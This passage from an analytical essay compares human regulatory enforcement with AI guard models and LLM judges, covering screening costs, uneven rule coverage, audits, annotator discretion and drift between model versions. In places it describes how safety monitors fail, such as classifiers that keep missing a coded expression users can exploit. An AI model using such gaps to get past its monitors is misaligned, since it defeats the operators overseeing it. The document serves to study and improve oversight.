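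This pattern may look stronger than it is, because the same researchers rated both the causes and the results. They relied heavily on interviews, and people in a badly overloaded agency may also describe its politicians and morale more gloomily. The 2024 study used 140 interviews on 16 agencies, and only 41 were with the agencies' own staff, so the others help to check such accounts. The ratings do not measure how many inspections or permits an agency failed to deal with. All six Portuguese organisations had high triage and seven of the eight Danish ones had low triage, so other differences between the countries could also explain part of the pattern.

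Contrasts within a country are therefore more informative. In Britain, the Environment Agency had high triage while local authorities responsible for environmental policy had low triage. The book's chapter *The United Kingdom* explains that local authorities often had good relations with policymakers and could earn money by selling services. The pattern was reversed in Denmark, where Knill, Steinebach and Zink found in the chapter *Denmark* that local environmental authorities postponed or neglected tasks while central agencies coped with a similar growth in duties. Denmark's environmental agency has a formal procedure that requires policymakers to assess whether it can enforce a new regulation before they adopt it.

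When new policies overload an agency, it can ask for more resources, and its staff can put in extra effort because they believe in the rules. A guard model can do neither, so it will enforce some of the rules less well unless the operator notices the overload and pays for more computing capacity.

### A cheap screen before a careful reader

AI operators also have to decide which cases get an expensive check. In two-stage screening, which OpenAI uses with Safety Reasoner, a fast classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower model that reasons about the policy. OpenAI's first-stage classifiers have high recall, meaning they catch a large share of the violations but usually raise more false alarms.

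Suppose a million cases contain 100 violations. The classifier catches 95 of them and also flags 2 percent of the harmless cases, so it passes 20,093 cases to the reasoning model. If the reasoning model recognises 90 percent of the violations it receives, it catches about 86.

If the reasoning model costs 50 times as much per case as the classifier, this arrangement costs about 4 percent as much as full review. Running the classifier on every case accounts for 2 percent, and running the reasoning model on the flagged cases accounts for the other 2 percent. In general, the cost as a share of full review is 1/k + f, where k is the reasoning model's cost per case divided by the classifier's, and f is the share of cases the classifier flags. The table compares this arrangement with alternatives that use the same reasoning model.

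| Arrangement | Violations caught, out of 100 | Cost, as a share of full review |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model reads everything | 90 | 100% |
| Classifier catches 95 and flags 2% of harmless cases | 86 | 4% |
| More suspicious classifier catches 99 and flags 10% of harmless cases | 89 | 12% |
| Reasoning model reads a random 4% | 4 | 4% |

A perfect reasoning model would raise the number of violations caught in the second arrangement from 86 to 95, but it could not catch the five that the classifier missed. The third arrangement's classifier flags more content and catches some of those five, but switching to that arrangement triples the cost and catches fewer than four more violations in total. That might be worthwhile for instructions on making a biological weapon, but probably not for rude comments.

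In this example, screening catches about 24 times as many violations as random review at the same cost, whereas targeting in Gujarat had a threefold advantage. The two numbers measure different things, and the first is based on invented accuracies. But an operator whose classifier had signals as poor as the Gujarat regulator's would gain much less from screening than the table suggests.

Violations are so rare in the example that they make up only about one in 210 flagged cases. If the second-stage reasoning model wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the harmless cases it received, it would produce 200 false alarms alongside 86 correct ones. The model therefore has to be good at clearing harmless cases as well as recognising violations.

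The five missed violations may also have something in common, such as an unusual language or a coded expression. The classifier would then keep missing violations of that kind, and a user who discovered the expression could use it repeatedly. The Environment Agency can upgrade an incident when new reports arrive, but a conversation that the classifier has passed is usually not reviewed again.

Even selective review can take a lot of computing power. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning took 16 percent of computing power, or about 19 units for every 100 used on everything else. OpenAI gave this figure in October 2025 without stating how many conversations Safety Reasoner had reviewed. If reviewing a conversation took as much computing as producing it, that share would cover about one conversation in five. If each review took less, the same share would cover more conversations, so the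 share alone does not show how selective OpenAI was.

OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so users do not have to wait for the result, and can still intervene if the review finds a violation. This gives each check more time but does not reduce the computing it needs, so OpenAI still has to choose which cases to review.

### Rules that guards neglect by accident

A guard can read every case and still enforce only some of the rules. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, education and computer code. They collected over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policy documents and had language models write examples that broke these rules. For each violation, they also produced a harmless example on the same topic. The table shows the share of violations that four of the guards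 caught in some of the fields.

| Violations caught, percent | Messages on social media | EU data protection law | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 36.3 | 60.2 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8 | 3.4 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6 | 87.8 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.1 | 90.2 | 50.3 | 86.2 |

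An operator who chose Llama Guard 4 for its cybersecurity results would have left data protection rules almost entirely unenforced. Coverage also varied within a single field. Under Instagram's policies, the guards' average F1 score was 71.5 percent for hate speech but 27.3 percent for misrepresenting one's identity.

Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions of a guard cover more risks but may do worse on common ones. They base this on Instagram, where the average F1 score rose from 29.4 percent for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 percent for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2 percent, while the score for hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions. Coverage can also shrink, since Llama Guard 4 caught far fewer violations of data protection law than Llama Guard 2 did. An operator who installs an update may therefore stop enforcing a rule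 without changing the policy.

Llama Guard got better at detecting misinformation but worse at data protection, which resembles an agency moving its staff from old policies to new ones. The cause may be different, though. The agency has a fixed number of working hours to divide, but nobody has shown that Llama Guard's improvement caused its decline. A change in the training examples could have caused the decline by itself. Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version also had a higher average score than its 5-billion-parameter version, so greater capacity does not guarantee broader coverage.

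The Environment Agency's managers also knew which incidents they had chosen to neglect and could return to them when they had more staff, whereas a guard's developers may not know which rules it enforces poorly until somebody tests each rule separately. The errors are easy to overlook because they are mostly missed violations. On social media content, about 70 percent of the guards' alarms were correct, but the guards caught only 48 percent of the violations. An operator who reviewed only the alarms would think the guards performed much better than they did.

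The *Poly-Guard* results do not show how well current guards would do, since all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the products were also never meant for all of these fields. A filter for hate and violence, for example, will miss insider trading, and an operator who relies on it to enforce a financial policy is making a mistake.

Uneven coverage is especially harmful in the first stage of screening. Suppose 95 of the 100 violations in the earlier example concern familiar rules and five concern a rule that was missing from the classifier's training. The classifier could catch 94 of the familiar violations and one of the others. Its overall recall would still be 95 percent, but the operator would hardly be enforcing the unfamiliar rule. Even a reasoning model that applied this rule perfectly could catch only one of the five violations, because the classifier would not pass on the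 other four.

### What random audits add

Targeting sends enforcers where existing knowledge suggests there are violations, so it provides little information about the cases they don't check. An agency that inspects only suspicious factories cannot tell whether the others follow the rules. Similarly, if an operator trains a new classifier only on cases that the old one flagged, the training data will contain few examples of what the old one missed. A random audit avoids this problem by giving every case a known chance of review, however harmless it looks.

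The Gujarat results give a rough idea of how much pollution reduction an agency gives up to get this information. If a random inspection achieves a third as much as a targeted one, an agency that makes a tenth of its inspections random will lose about 7 percent of its effect on pollution. But it gets an unbiased picture of the other factories, which may improve its targeting later. The random visits in the experiment also allowed Duflo and colleagues to estimate the value of the regulator's own choices about where to inspect.

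Random checks can also reveal problems with the enforcers. Gujarat required some factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of this system among 473 factories in the same experiment. Under the reform, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common fund, and the auditors could earn a small bonus for accurate reports. The researchers secretly measured pollution again after the auditors had left. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that these repeat measurements showed 59 percent of factories in violation, and it called the existing audit system corrupt.

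Under the reform, auditors reported more truthfully and factories reduced their emissions. But the experiment changed the auditors' pay and assignment as well as adding the checks, so it does not show how much the checks achieved by themselves. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* describes how Gujarat adopted random assignment, independent payment and random checks of auditors' reports together in January 2015.

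Random audits are much less informative when violations are rare. If 59 percent of factories are in violation, checking 100 at random should turn up about 59 violators. In the screening example, the classifier passes 979,907 cases, of which five are violations. The operator would have to review about 196,000 of them at random to expect to encounter one violation. Reviewing that many with the reasoning model would cost almost five times as much as the whole two-stage system.

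A smaller audit could also mislead the operator. If the operator reviewed 10,000 of the passed cases and found no violations, the usual statistical bound would put the violation rate among passed cases below about 0.03 percent. That still allows for up to 294 missed violations, roughly three times as many as the classifier caught. The operator could rule out a disastrous failure but could not confirm that the classifier catches 95 percent of violations.

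An operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some groups more heavily, such as cases that the classifier almost flagged or fields where tests have shown poor coverage. As long as every case has a known chance of selection, the operator can correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. The operator can also plant test cases that break a particular rule and count how many the classifier catches. If the classifier's true recall is 95 percent, a test with 1,000 planted violations would usually measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points. Measuring recall this way takes much less work than searching for rare real violations, but planted cases only cover kinds of violation that somebody has thought of. Random audits of real cases can find other kinds, though an operator may have to wait a long time for the first one.

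## Discretion and disagreement when rules conflict or give no answer

Auditors can count an enforcer's mistakes only if the written rule determines the right decision, and often it doesn't. When two food inspectors inspect the same kitchen and only one cites a violation, one of them may have misread the health code, or the code may allow both decisions. Training can correct a misreading, but if the code allows both decisions, the inspectors may keep disagreeing until someone decides which reading the agency prefers.

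### Where a rule stops giving answers

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules always leave some room for discretion. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it might or might not cover a child's electric toy car, and reading the rule more carefully won't settle the question. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words *open texture*. Legislators can't foresee every case, so an official who meets an unforeseen one must decide, for example, whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's fun.

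Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, replied that officials still have principles to guide them when the rules give no answer. A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, but a principle has weight and can be outweighed by another principle while remaining valid. He discussed an 1889 New York case in which a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The law on wills seemed to give him the property, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

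For Hart, two judges who disagree about the toy car can therefore both be acting within the law. Dworkin thought that the principles, properly weighed, usually support one decision better than the other, so at least one judge is mistaken, even if nobody can prove which.

An agency can avoid part of this dispute by stating where its officials may choose. A training exercise in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias 2017) does this for a rule that lets restaurants keep food unrefrigerated for up to four hours if they meet five conditions, including having written procedures and labeling the food with a discard time. In one case, a restaurant is still selling wraps that have passed their four hours. Inspectors have no discretion here, so one who lets it pass has made an error. In another, a restaurant handles its cooked meats correctly but can't find its written procedures, and inspectors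 have not found it using the four-hour rule before. An inspector may cite the restaurant, or pass it and ask for the procedures by the next visit, so two inspectors can disagree without either being wrong.

### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Becky Elias managed the food programme of the health department for Seattle and King County, which planned to display a safety rating at each restaurant. The ratings would soon make differences between inspectors visible to customers. Elias and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran a randomised trial of peer review to measure these differences and try to reduce them.

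Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, took part in peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, outside the area that either normally covered. They took turns leading the inspection, but each filled in a separate form, and they compared results afterward. In weekly meetings, the group discussed the parts of the code that had caused the most disagreement, and the department wrote guidance on them. The other inspectors worked as before.

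The paired inspectors cited major code items differently in about 60 percent of inspections, although they were looking at identical conditions. In one restaurant, they disagreed about whether to cite a Caesar dressing made with raw eggs.

Inspectors may disagree less than this number suggests, because small differences add up across items, as a guard's mistakes do across rules. Two inspectors who agreed on each of ten questions 91 percent of the time, independently of the other questions, would still disagree on at least one question in 61 percent of kitchens. A restaurant owner would still notice, since one major item can change a rating.

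Accounts of the trial differ on what the inspectors disagreed about. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the pairs cited items differently even when they agreed on the risks. In Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), the department likewise attributes the 60 percent to how inspectors documented possible violations. But Ho and Elias wrote in a 2016 article that the inspectors also differed in how serious they thought a risk was. Such differences leave customers unequally protected, whereas inspectors who agree on a danger but record it differently may still correct it equally well on the spot. The first account is therefore more reassuring, and the department had a reason to prefer it.

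In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) analysed more than 28,000 ordinary inspections by both groups to find out whether peer review changed how inspectors worked alone. The programme led inspectors in the peer review group to detect and score 17 to 19 percent more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors in that group also shrank.

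More citations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections, since colleagues can persuade each other to read the rules too strictly. But the inspectors clearly learned some useful things from each other. One experienced inspector always asked deli managers to take their meat slicer apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be dirty inside, and several colleagues said they had learned from him. The trial also combined the joint visits with meetings and new guidance, so it doesn't show how much the visits would have achieved alone.

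The county made peer review permanent, with every food inspector taking part once every month or two. Elias calculates that this raises the time an inspector spends on meetings, training and quality checks from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7 to 9 percent of working time. For every 47 inspectors, the extra 44 hours each add up to about one full-time job. The trial took more time. If two inspectors on a joint visit do the work of one, a joint day every week reduces their inspections by about a tenth. Neither figure includes the work of Ho's team, which, as Elias told Stanford Lawyer, helped to design the trial and analyse the data.

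Inspectors still differed considerably after the trial, so the county designed its ratings to allow for this. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, found that inspectors cited critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, much more reliably than other violations. According to the Cato Institute, the department had introduced a checklist for critical violations in 2005; a later section considers whether it helped. The ratings use only critical violations, averaged over up to four inspections, and compare each restaurant with others in its postal area. Because inspectors mostly work in fixed areas, a strict inspector no longer lowers a restaurant's rating relative to its neighbours. But the comparison also hides any real differences in cleanliness between areas, and elected officials objected to it.

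### When principles conflict in AI training

AI developers depend on similar judgment when they ask people, called annotators, which of two chatbot replies is better. They use the answers to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Annotators are often told little more than to pick the better or safer reply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the annotators' room for choice *alignment discretion* and proposes ways to measure it.

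The method starts with a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm"; this study uses 21. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o decides which of two replies follows it better, or whether the principle favours neither. Buyl and colleagues treat these answers as the correct reading of each principle.

In one example, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix the résumé. GPT-4o judged that the question better followed "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good", while the offer better followed "be helpful" and "be non-threatening". It listed no preference under the other 17 principles. The principles conflict, so the annotator has to decide which matter more. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet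 chose the question. DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

If at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus. Buyl and colleagues define an annotator's *arbitrariness* as the share of consensus cases in which the annotator overrides the principles and picks the other reply. If no principle favours either reply, the annotator can choose freely. Which category a case falls into depends heavily on the list of principles. Without "be helpful" and "be non-threatening", the résumé example would be a consensus case and DeepSeek-V3's choice would count as arbitrary.

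To infer an annotator's priorities, Buyl and colleagues treat each conflict as a set of matches between principles. The human choice in the résumé example counts as four wins, because each of the two principles behind the question beats each of the two behind the offer. Over thousands of examples, this gives the share of matches that each principle wins against each other one. A single weight *w* for each principle then summarises these shares, much as a rating summarises a chess player's results. The probability that principle A beats principle B is

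1 / (1 + e^(−(w_A − w_B))).

If A's weight is 1.1 higher than B's, A should win 75 percent of their conflicts. If B's weight is also 1.1 higher than C's, A should beat C 90 percent of the time. The formula puts an annotator's priorities on a single scale, so it can't represent an annotator who puts honesty above kindness in medical questions and below it in condolences.

Buyl and colleagues compare two annotators by their *discrepancy*, the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a discrepancy of 0, and unrelated rankings average 50 percent. The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices, one from Anthropic about harmless replies and one from Peking University about safety and helpfulness.

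| Percent | Overrode a consensus (Anthropic) | Overrode a consensus (Peking) | Discrepancy from people (Anthropic) | Discrepancy from people (Peking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9 | 14.4 | | |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B after training with a reward model | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
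| Mistral-7B after training with a reward model | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

GPT-4o overrode the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but only because the consensus consisted of its own judgments.

The human annotators' 28.9 percent may not reflect carelessness, and Buyl and colleagues' comparison of current practice to a kangaroo court seems too harsh. Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and nobody had asked them to apply these 21 principles. Many may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, which GPT-4o may have misread. The number therefore measures how far people's choices differed from one reading of one list, and it can't separate error from permitted disagreement.

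Conflicts made up only 15 to 20 percent of the examples, and no principle prevailed in all of them. In the Anthropic data, people gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. Annotators looking for the less harmful reply would naturally choose this way.

The reward models reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained with them did not. Llama-3 8B overrode the consensus in the Anthropic data 66.1 percent of the time before this training and 67.3 percent after it. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not pass human discretion on to a chatbot. However, the models were trained to write good replies, but tested on choosing between two replies written by others. Training could change what a model writes without changing which replies it chooses, so the result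 is weak evidence of how these chatbots treat their users.

Buyl and colleagues also treat all the people who annotated a dataset as one annotator. If helpfulness is chosen over harmlessness in 30 percent of conflicts, each person may choose it 30 percent of the time, or 30 percent of people may always choose it. In the Seattle trial, researchers could tell these situations apart because two inspectors judged the same kitchen. To do the same, a developer would have to give each example to several annotators and keep their answers separate.

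### Ranking homeless people for housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task normally done by officials of the kind Lipsky described. American cities have far fewer supported housing places than people who need them, and caseworkers help decide who gets one. Many cities score each household's vulnerability from a questionnaire about its housing history, health and social support. St. Louis has used two such scores, which inform the caseworkers' decisions but don't determine them.

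Pokharel and colleagues gave models the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and asked which should have priority for transitional housing, a long-term placement with support. They did this for about 40 percent of all possible pairs, which meant some 21,000 comparisons for the 325 single adults alone. They then combined the results into a ranking, with families and young people ranked separately. To keep the data confidential, they used two small models that ran on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

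When the same model ranked the same people twice, the two rankings were only weakly similar, with a rank correlation between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. Each run probably compared a different sample of pairs, but with so many comparisons, a model with steady preferences should have produced similar rankings. The details that seemed to drive the rankings also changed. For families, the most influential answer was staying on other people's sofas in one Llama ranking and living in a car in the next.

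The models' rankings also had almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This is weaker evidence against the models than the difference between runs, because the instructions did not include the scoring rules or say that the most vulnerable should come first, which left the meaning of priority up to the models. Pokharel and colleagues therefore did not test whether the models could apply the official rule.

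The models also didn't match caseworkers' decisions any better than the official scores did. Among single adults, the main official score ranked someone who received intensive help above someone who didn't 69 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for Llama. Among families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance, partly because decisions also depend on which places are free that week.

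In a second experiment, eight mostly larger models judged ten pairs of households from short tables, ten times each. Each model usually made the same choice every time it saw a given pair, but the models differed from one another. When they saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, most consistently favoured the household with the lower risk, but GPT-3.5 favoured the one with the higher risk 94 percent of the time. Whoever chose a city's model would therefore also be choosing which households the city helps first, perhaps without knowing it.

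These models are all old, and the two in the ranking experiment were small even by 2025 standards. Current models would probably be more consistent from run to run, but a city might still disagree with their priorities.

### Scattered and uniform error

A model can be as accurate as officials but repeat the same errors wherever it runs, while officials' errors are scattered. Suppose 1,000 people apply for housing and 100 of them are staying with friends. In one city, each official gets a random 10 percent of cases wrong. Another city uses a model that wrongly refuses all 100 people staying with friends and makes no other mistakes.

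| | Officials with scattered errors | One model with a uniform error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all 1,000 applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions among the 100 staying with friends | 10 | 100 |
| How often two separate decisions on the same case agree | 82% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions left after everyone wronged gets a new decision | 10 | 100 |

The model would do better than the officials on a test of consistency because it gives the same answer every time. But appeals are useless if the same model reviews them, and the harm from its errors falls entirely on one group. The officials are less consistent, but a second opinion corrects most of their errors.

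Peer review catches only errors that the reviewers don't share. The Seattle pairs found the unclear parts of the code because they disagreed about them, and two copies of one model would rarely disagree. Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict has the same limit, since it removes the variation between runs but keeps the shared mistake. The reviewer has to be a person or a model that makes different mistakes, and not every other model does. In the Anthropic data, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, from three different companies, all mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

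Models can also differ widely when an instruction gives almost no direction. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to files from an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing, with instructions as vague as "Do what you want." The share of runs in which a model wrote a file or set itself a task ranged from 0 percent for one model to 90 percent for another, although much of what the more active model wrote was empty or generic. Runs of the same model tended to resemble each other, and the choice of model made more difference than the wording of the instruction. None of these models had a policy to enforce, so the experiment only suggests what a guard might do where its policy gives no answer. But the results fit the second housing experiment, in which each model handled what the policy left open in its own fairly regular way.

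Officials can share errors too, for example if they all had the same poor training or hold the same prejudice. And a model's verdicts can vary between runs, as the housing rankings did. An operator therefore has to measure both kinds of error, by running the same case several times and by checking groups of similar cases against an independent judgment.

### When discretion does more good than harm

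The case for discretion is that an official can respond to facts the rule leaves out. The Gujarat regulator chose dirtier factories to inspect than a random rule did. Pokharel and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier research on housing, where caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to households that were less vulnerable than those a strict neediest-first rule would have chosen, but that gained more from it. Tighter rules can't fully replace this judgment. *Physician, Review Thyself!*, a law professor's Notice & Comment blog post about the Seattle trial, gives the example of medicine, where guidelines can't tell a doctor how to treat an atypical patient.

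The case against discretion is that people in the same position are treated differently. Ho and Elias report that immigration judges in New York granted asylum in 6 to 91 percent of their cases, even though the court assigned cases without regard to their merits. The extremes exaggerate the problem, since a judge with few cases can have an unusual rate by chance. But chance alone can't easily explain such a wide range, and an applicant's future may have depended largely on which judge heard the case.

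Stricter rules don't always reduce such differences. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) cites evidence that criminal sentencing rules made judges' decisions more alike, but also that overly complex rules can make officials' decisions differ more.

Researchers could test whether discretion is worth keeping in a particular agency by giving the same 100 files to two officials who don't confer. Suppose each departs from the official housing score in 20 cases. If their departures had nothing to do with the cases, they would both depart in about four. If they both depart in 15, they are probably responding to something in the files that the score misses, and the agency might add it to the score. A small overlap would suggest that the outcome depends mainly on who gets the file, which strengthens the argument for a stricter rule or for peer review.

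A large overlap could still come from a shared prejudice, so the researchers would also need to know what happened to people afterwards. Ideally, the agency would let officials depart from the score in randomly chosen cases and make them follow it in the rest. If fewer households became homeless again where officials had a choice, their discretion would be doing some good. An agency could test a model's discretion in the same way, but two runs of one model can't replace the two officials, because the runs may overlap almost completely whatever the reason. The comparison needs experienced caseworkers or models with different tendencies.

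Such a trial works for housing because the city can count who becomes homeless again. It would be much harder for asylum, where nobody can easily track people after a judge sends them away. Even if the results were good, many people would object to an asylum system that decided more cases well on average but made the outcome depend on which judge heard the case. For a guard that hides rude comments, though, an operator might reasonably accept some inconsistency in return for better judgment of unusual cases.

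## Drift: how the applied rule moves away from the written one

*Drift* is a change over time in the distance between the written rule and the applied one. For example, an inspector can judge similar kitchens differently a year apart. This differs from two inspectors disagreeing about the same kitchen on the same day. Drift can start with a change in the text, the enforcer or the cases.

| What changes | Officials | Models |
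|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Boston housing staff keep serving their usual clients under a new procedure | A guard keeps the categories it learned in training |
| The enforcer | Welfare workers pick up their colleagues' ways of sorting clients | An operator installs a new version of the model |
| The cases | Employers change how they insure their staff, under the same law | A guard built for conversations starts to receive records of AI agents |

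Drift can also narrow the gap between the written rule and the applied one. In Lipsky's account, veterans' hospitals began to permit outpatient care, which brought the written rule closer to what doctors were already doing.

### When only the text changes

The Boston housing staff knew about the new procedure and worked around it. A fixed-taxonomy guard fails to follow a revision for the simpler reason that editing the policy document doesn't change what the guard learned in training. The operator can add the new text to the guard's input, but the guard has not learned to use such text if it never affected the correct answer during training.

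*AdaGuard* shows how few violations a monitor may flag. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard on the 543 conversations in DynaGuard's test, each with its own policy, and 267 of the conversations broke that policy. The published rates imply that the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions each flagged only six conversations, five of them correctly for the smaller version and all six for the larger. An operator who saw so few alarms, nearly all of them justified, might have concluded that users were behaving well.

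Retraining can move the boundary. The researchers trained Qwen3Guard further on examples with varied policies. On the same test, the 4-billion-parameter version caught 73 percent of violations, up from 2 percent, but wrongly flagged about 29 percent of the compliant conversations.

A guard model that reads the written policy should not need retraining when the policy changes, but specialised training can make it use the text less effectively. Revisions that introduce unfamiliar concepts are especially difficult for it.

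### When only the enforcer changes

In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), Zacka draws on his eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning, the office had stopped seeing people without appointments, so he turned them away. That afternoon, a case manager whose client hadn't appeared told him to send her any walk-ins he thought needed to see her. His instructions didn't explain how to judge who did. He learned the standards from colleagues, whose advice varied considerably, so a client's chances of being seen could depend on whose advice the receptionist had followed.

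Where the rules give no answer, colleagues develop what Zacka calls informal taxonomies, which sort clients more finely than the official categories do. The Kirk Center's review of his book, *When the State Meets the Street*, says these taxonomies divide cases into "deserving" and "undeserving" and describes them as part of a downward spiral. Zacka is more hopeful about how colleagues affect one another. He says that staff with different outlooks in the same office keep each other alert to considerations they would otherwise neglect.

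Officials are supposed to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, but they lack the resources to be all of these at once. Many relieve the pressure by reducing the job to one part of it. Some become indifferent and just process cases, some concentrate on catching rule-breakers, and some devote themselves to the clients they most want to help. The rule they apply then changes, although the written rule stays the same. Zacka stresses that this can happen to dedicated and competent people, so a manager who looks only for corruption or incompetence will miss it. His fieldwork shows how the change happens, but because it covers only one agency, it can't show how common the change is or how many decisions it alters.

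A guard model's parameters stay the same until somebody replaces them, so its verdicts can change overnight but not gradually in this way. The best measurements come from a related use of language models, as judges that score a text against written criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, score 977 Brazilian student essays under the same instructions.

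| Version change | Change in average score, on a scale of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be chance. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years would have seen its students' writing appear to get much worse. The direction was also unpredictable, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much harsher.

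Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, likewise found no common direction of change when they replaced three judges of machine-learning research proposals with new versions. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so it was hardly stricter on average. The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score.

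The new version of the Mistral judge still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's lists did. Only its final score no longer reflected the difference. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version could still distinguish good computer code from bad. An operator who checked the new version by reading some of its explanations would probably have approved it.

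A guard usually returns a verdict instead of a score, so a general shift in strictness changes only the verdicts on cases near its threshold, though there can be many of these. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a judge of research proposals, the judge became stricter, and the two versions put 33 percent of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off. A guard probably sees a larger share of clear cases than such a judge does, so I would expect fewer of its verdicts to change.

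There is little direct evidence about deployed guards. In the closest measurement, Kang and colleagues compared guard versions and found that newer versions in a series can handle a broader range of risks. An update can therefore change which rules a guard enforces, but the comparison doesn't show what happened at any company that installed an update. Showing that would require the guard's verdicts on the same cases before and after the update, and few operators have published such records.

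### Training on an earlier guard's verdicts

Developers often use an existing guard to label the training examples for a new one, which is much cheaper than paying people to do it. The guard in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* was trained with Llama Guard 3's labels as the correct answers. Llama Guard 3 was the best of several candidates the developers tested, but its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was only 0.517.

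A smaller version of Llama Guard had largely failed to use the labels for self-harm and sensitive information. If the developers had chosen that version, the new guard's training data would have contained almost no examples labeled with either category. The new guard would then probably have missed both, even if the written policy listed them.

Errors can also build up over several generations. Suppose the first guard is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and each new guard departs from its predecessor's verdict in 5 percent of cases, whether or not that verdict was right. Some departures correct an error, but most create one, because most of the predecessor's verdicts were right. After *n* generations the error rate is

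0.5 − (0.5 − e)(1 − 2d)^n,

where *e* is the first guard's error rate and *d* is the share of departures. It comes to 14 percent after one generation, 18 percent after two and 21 percent after three. Yet each guard agrees with its predecessor 95 percent of the time, so a developer who tests every new guard on its predecessor's labels will see the same reassuring score each time. The developers who used Llama Guard 3 avoided this mistake by keeping its labels out of their test set.

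But departures from the earlier verdicts are not always random. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this kind of training raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 score by about 0.5 to 1.1 points, which the report attributes to removing noisy labels. A stray wrong label conflicts with the correct labels on similar examples, so a new model tends to learn the majority verdict. In a neglected category, the wrong labels are the majority, so the model tends to learn those instead. Random errors may therefore fade from one guard to the next while systematic ones persist. Both reports cover a single round of training, so the idea that errors grow over several generations is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on guards.

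### When only the cases change

The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses "drift" in a narrower sense. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), it means that a policy's effect changes while its structure stays the same, usually because society has changed around it. American social programmes mostly survived the attempts to cut them after the 1970s. But they were designed when a family's main risk was the father losing his income, and they offered less protection against divorce or unstable work.

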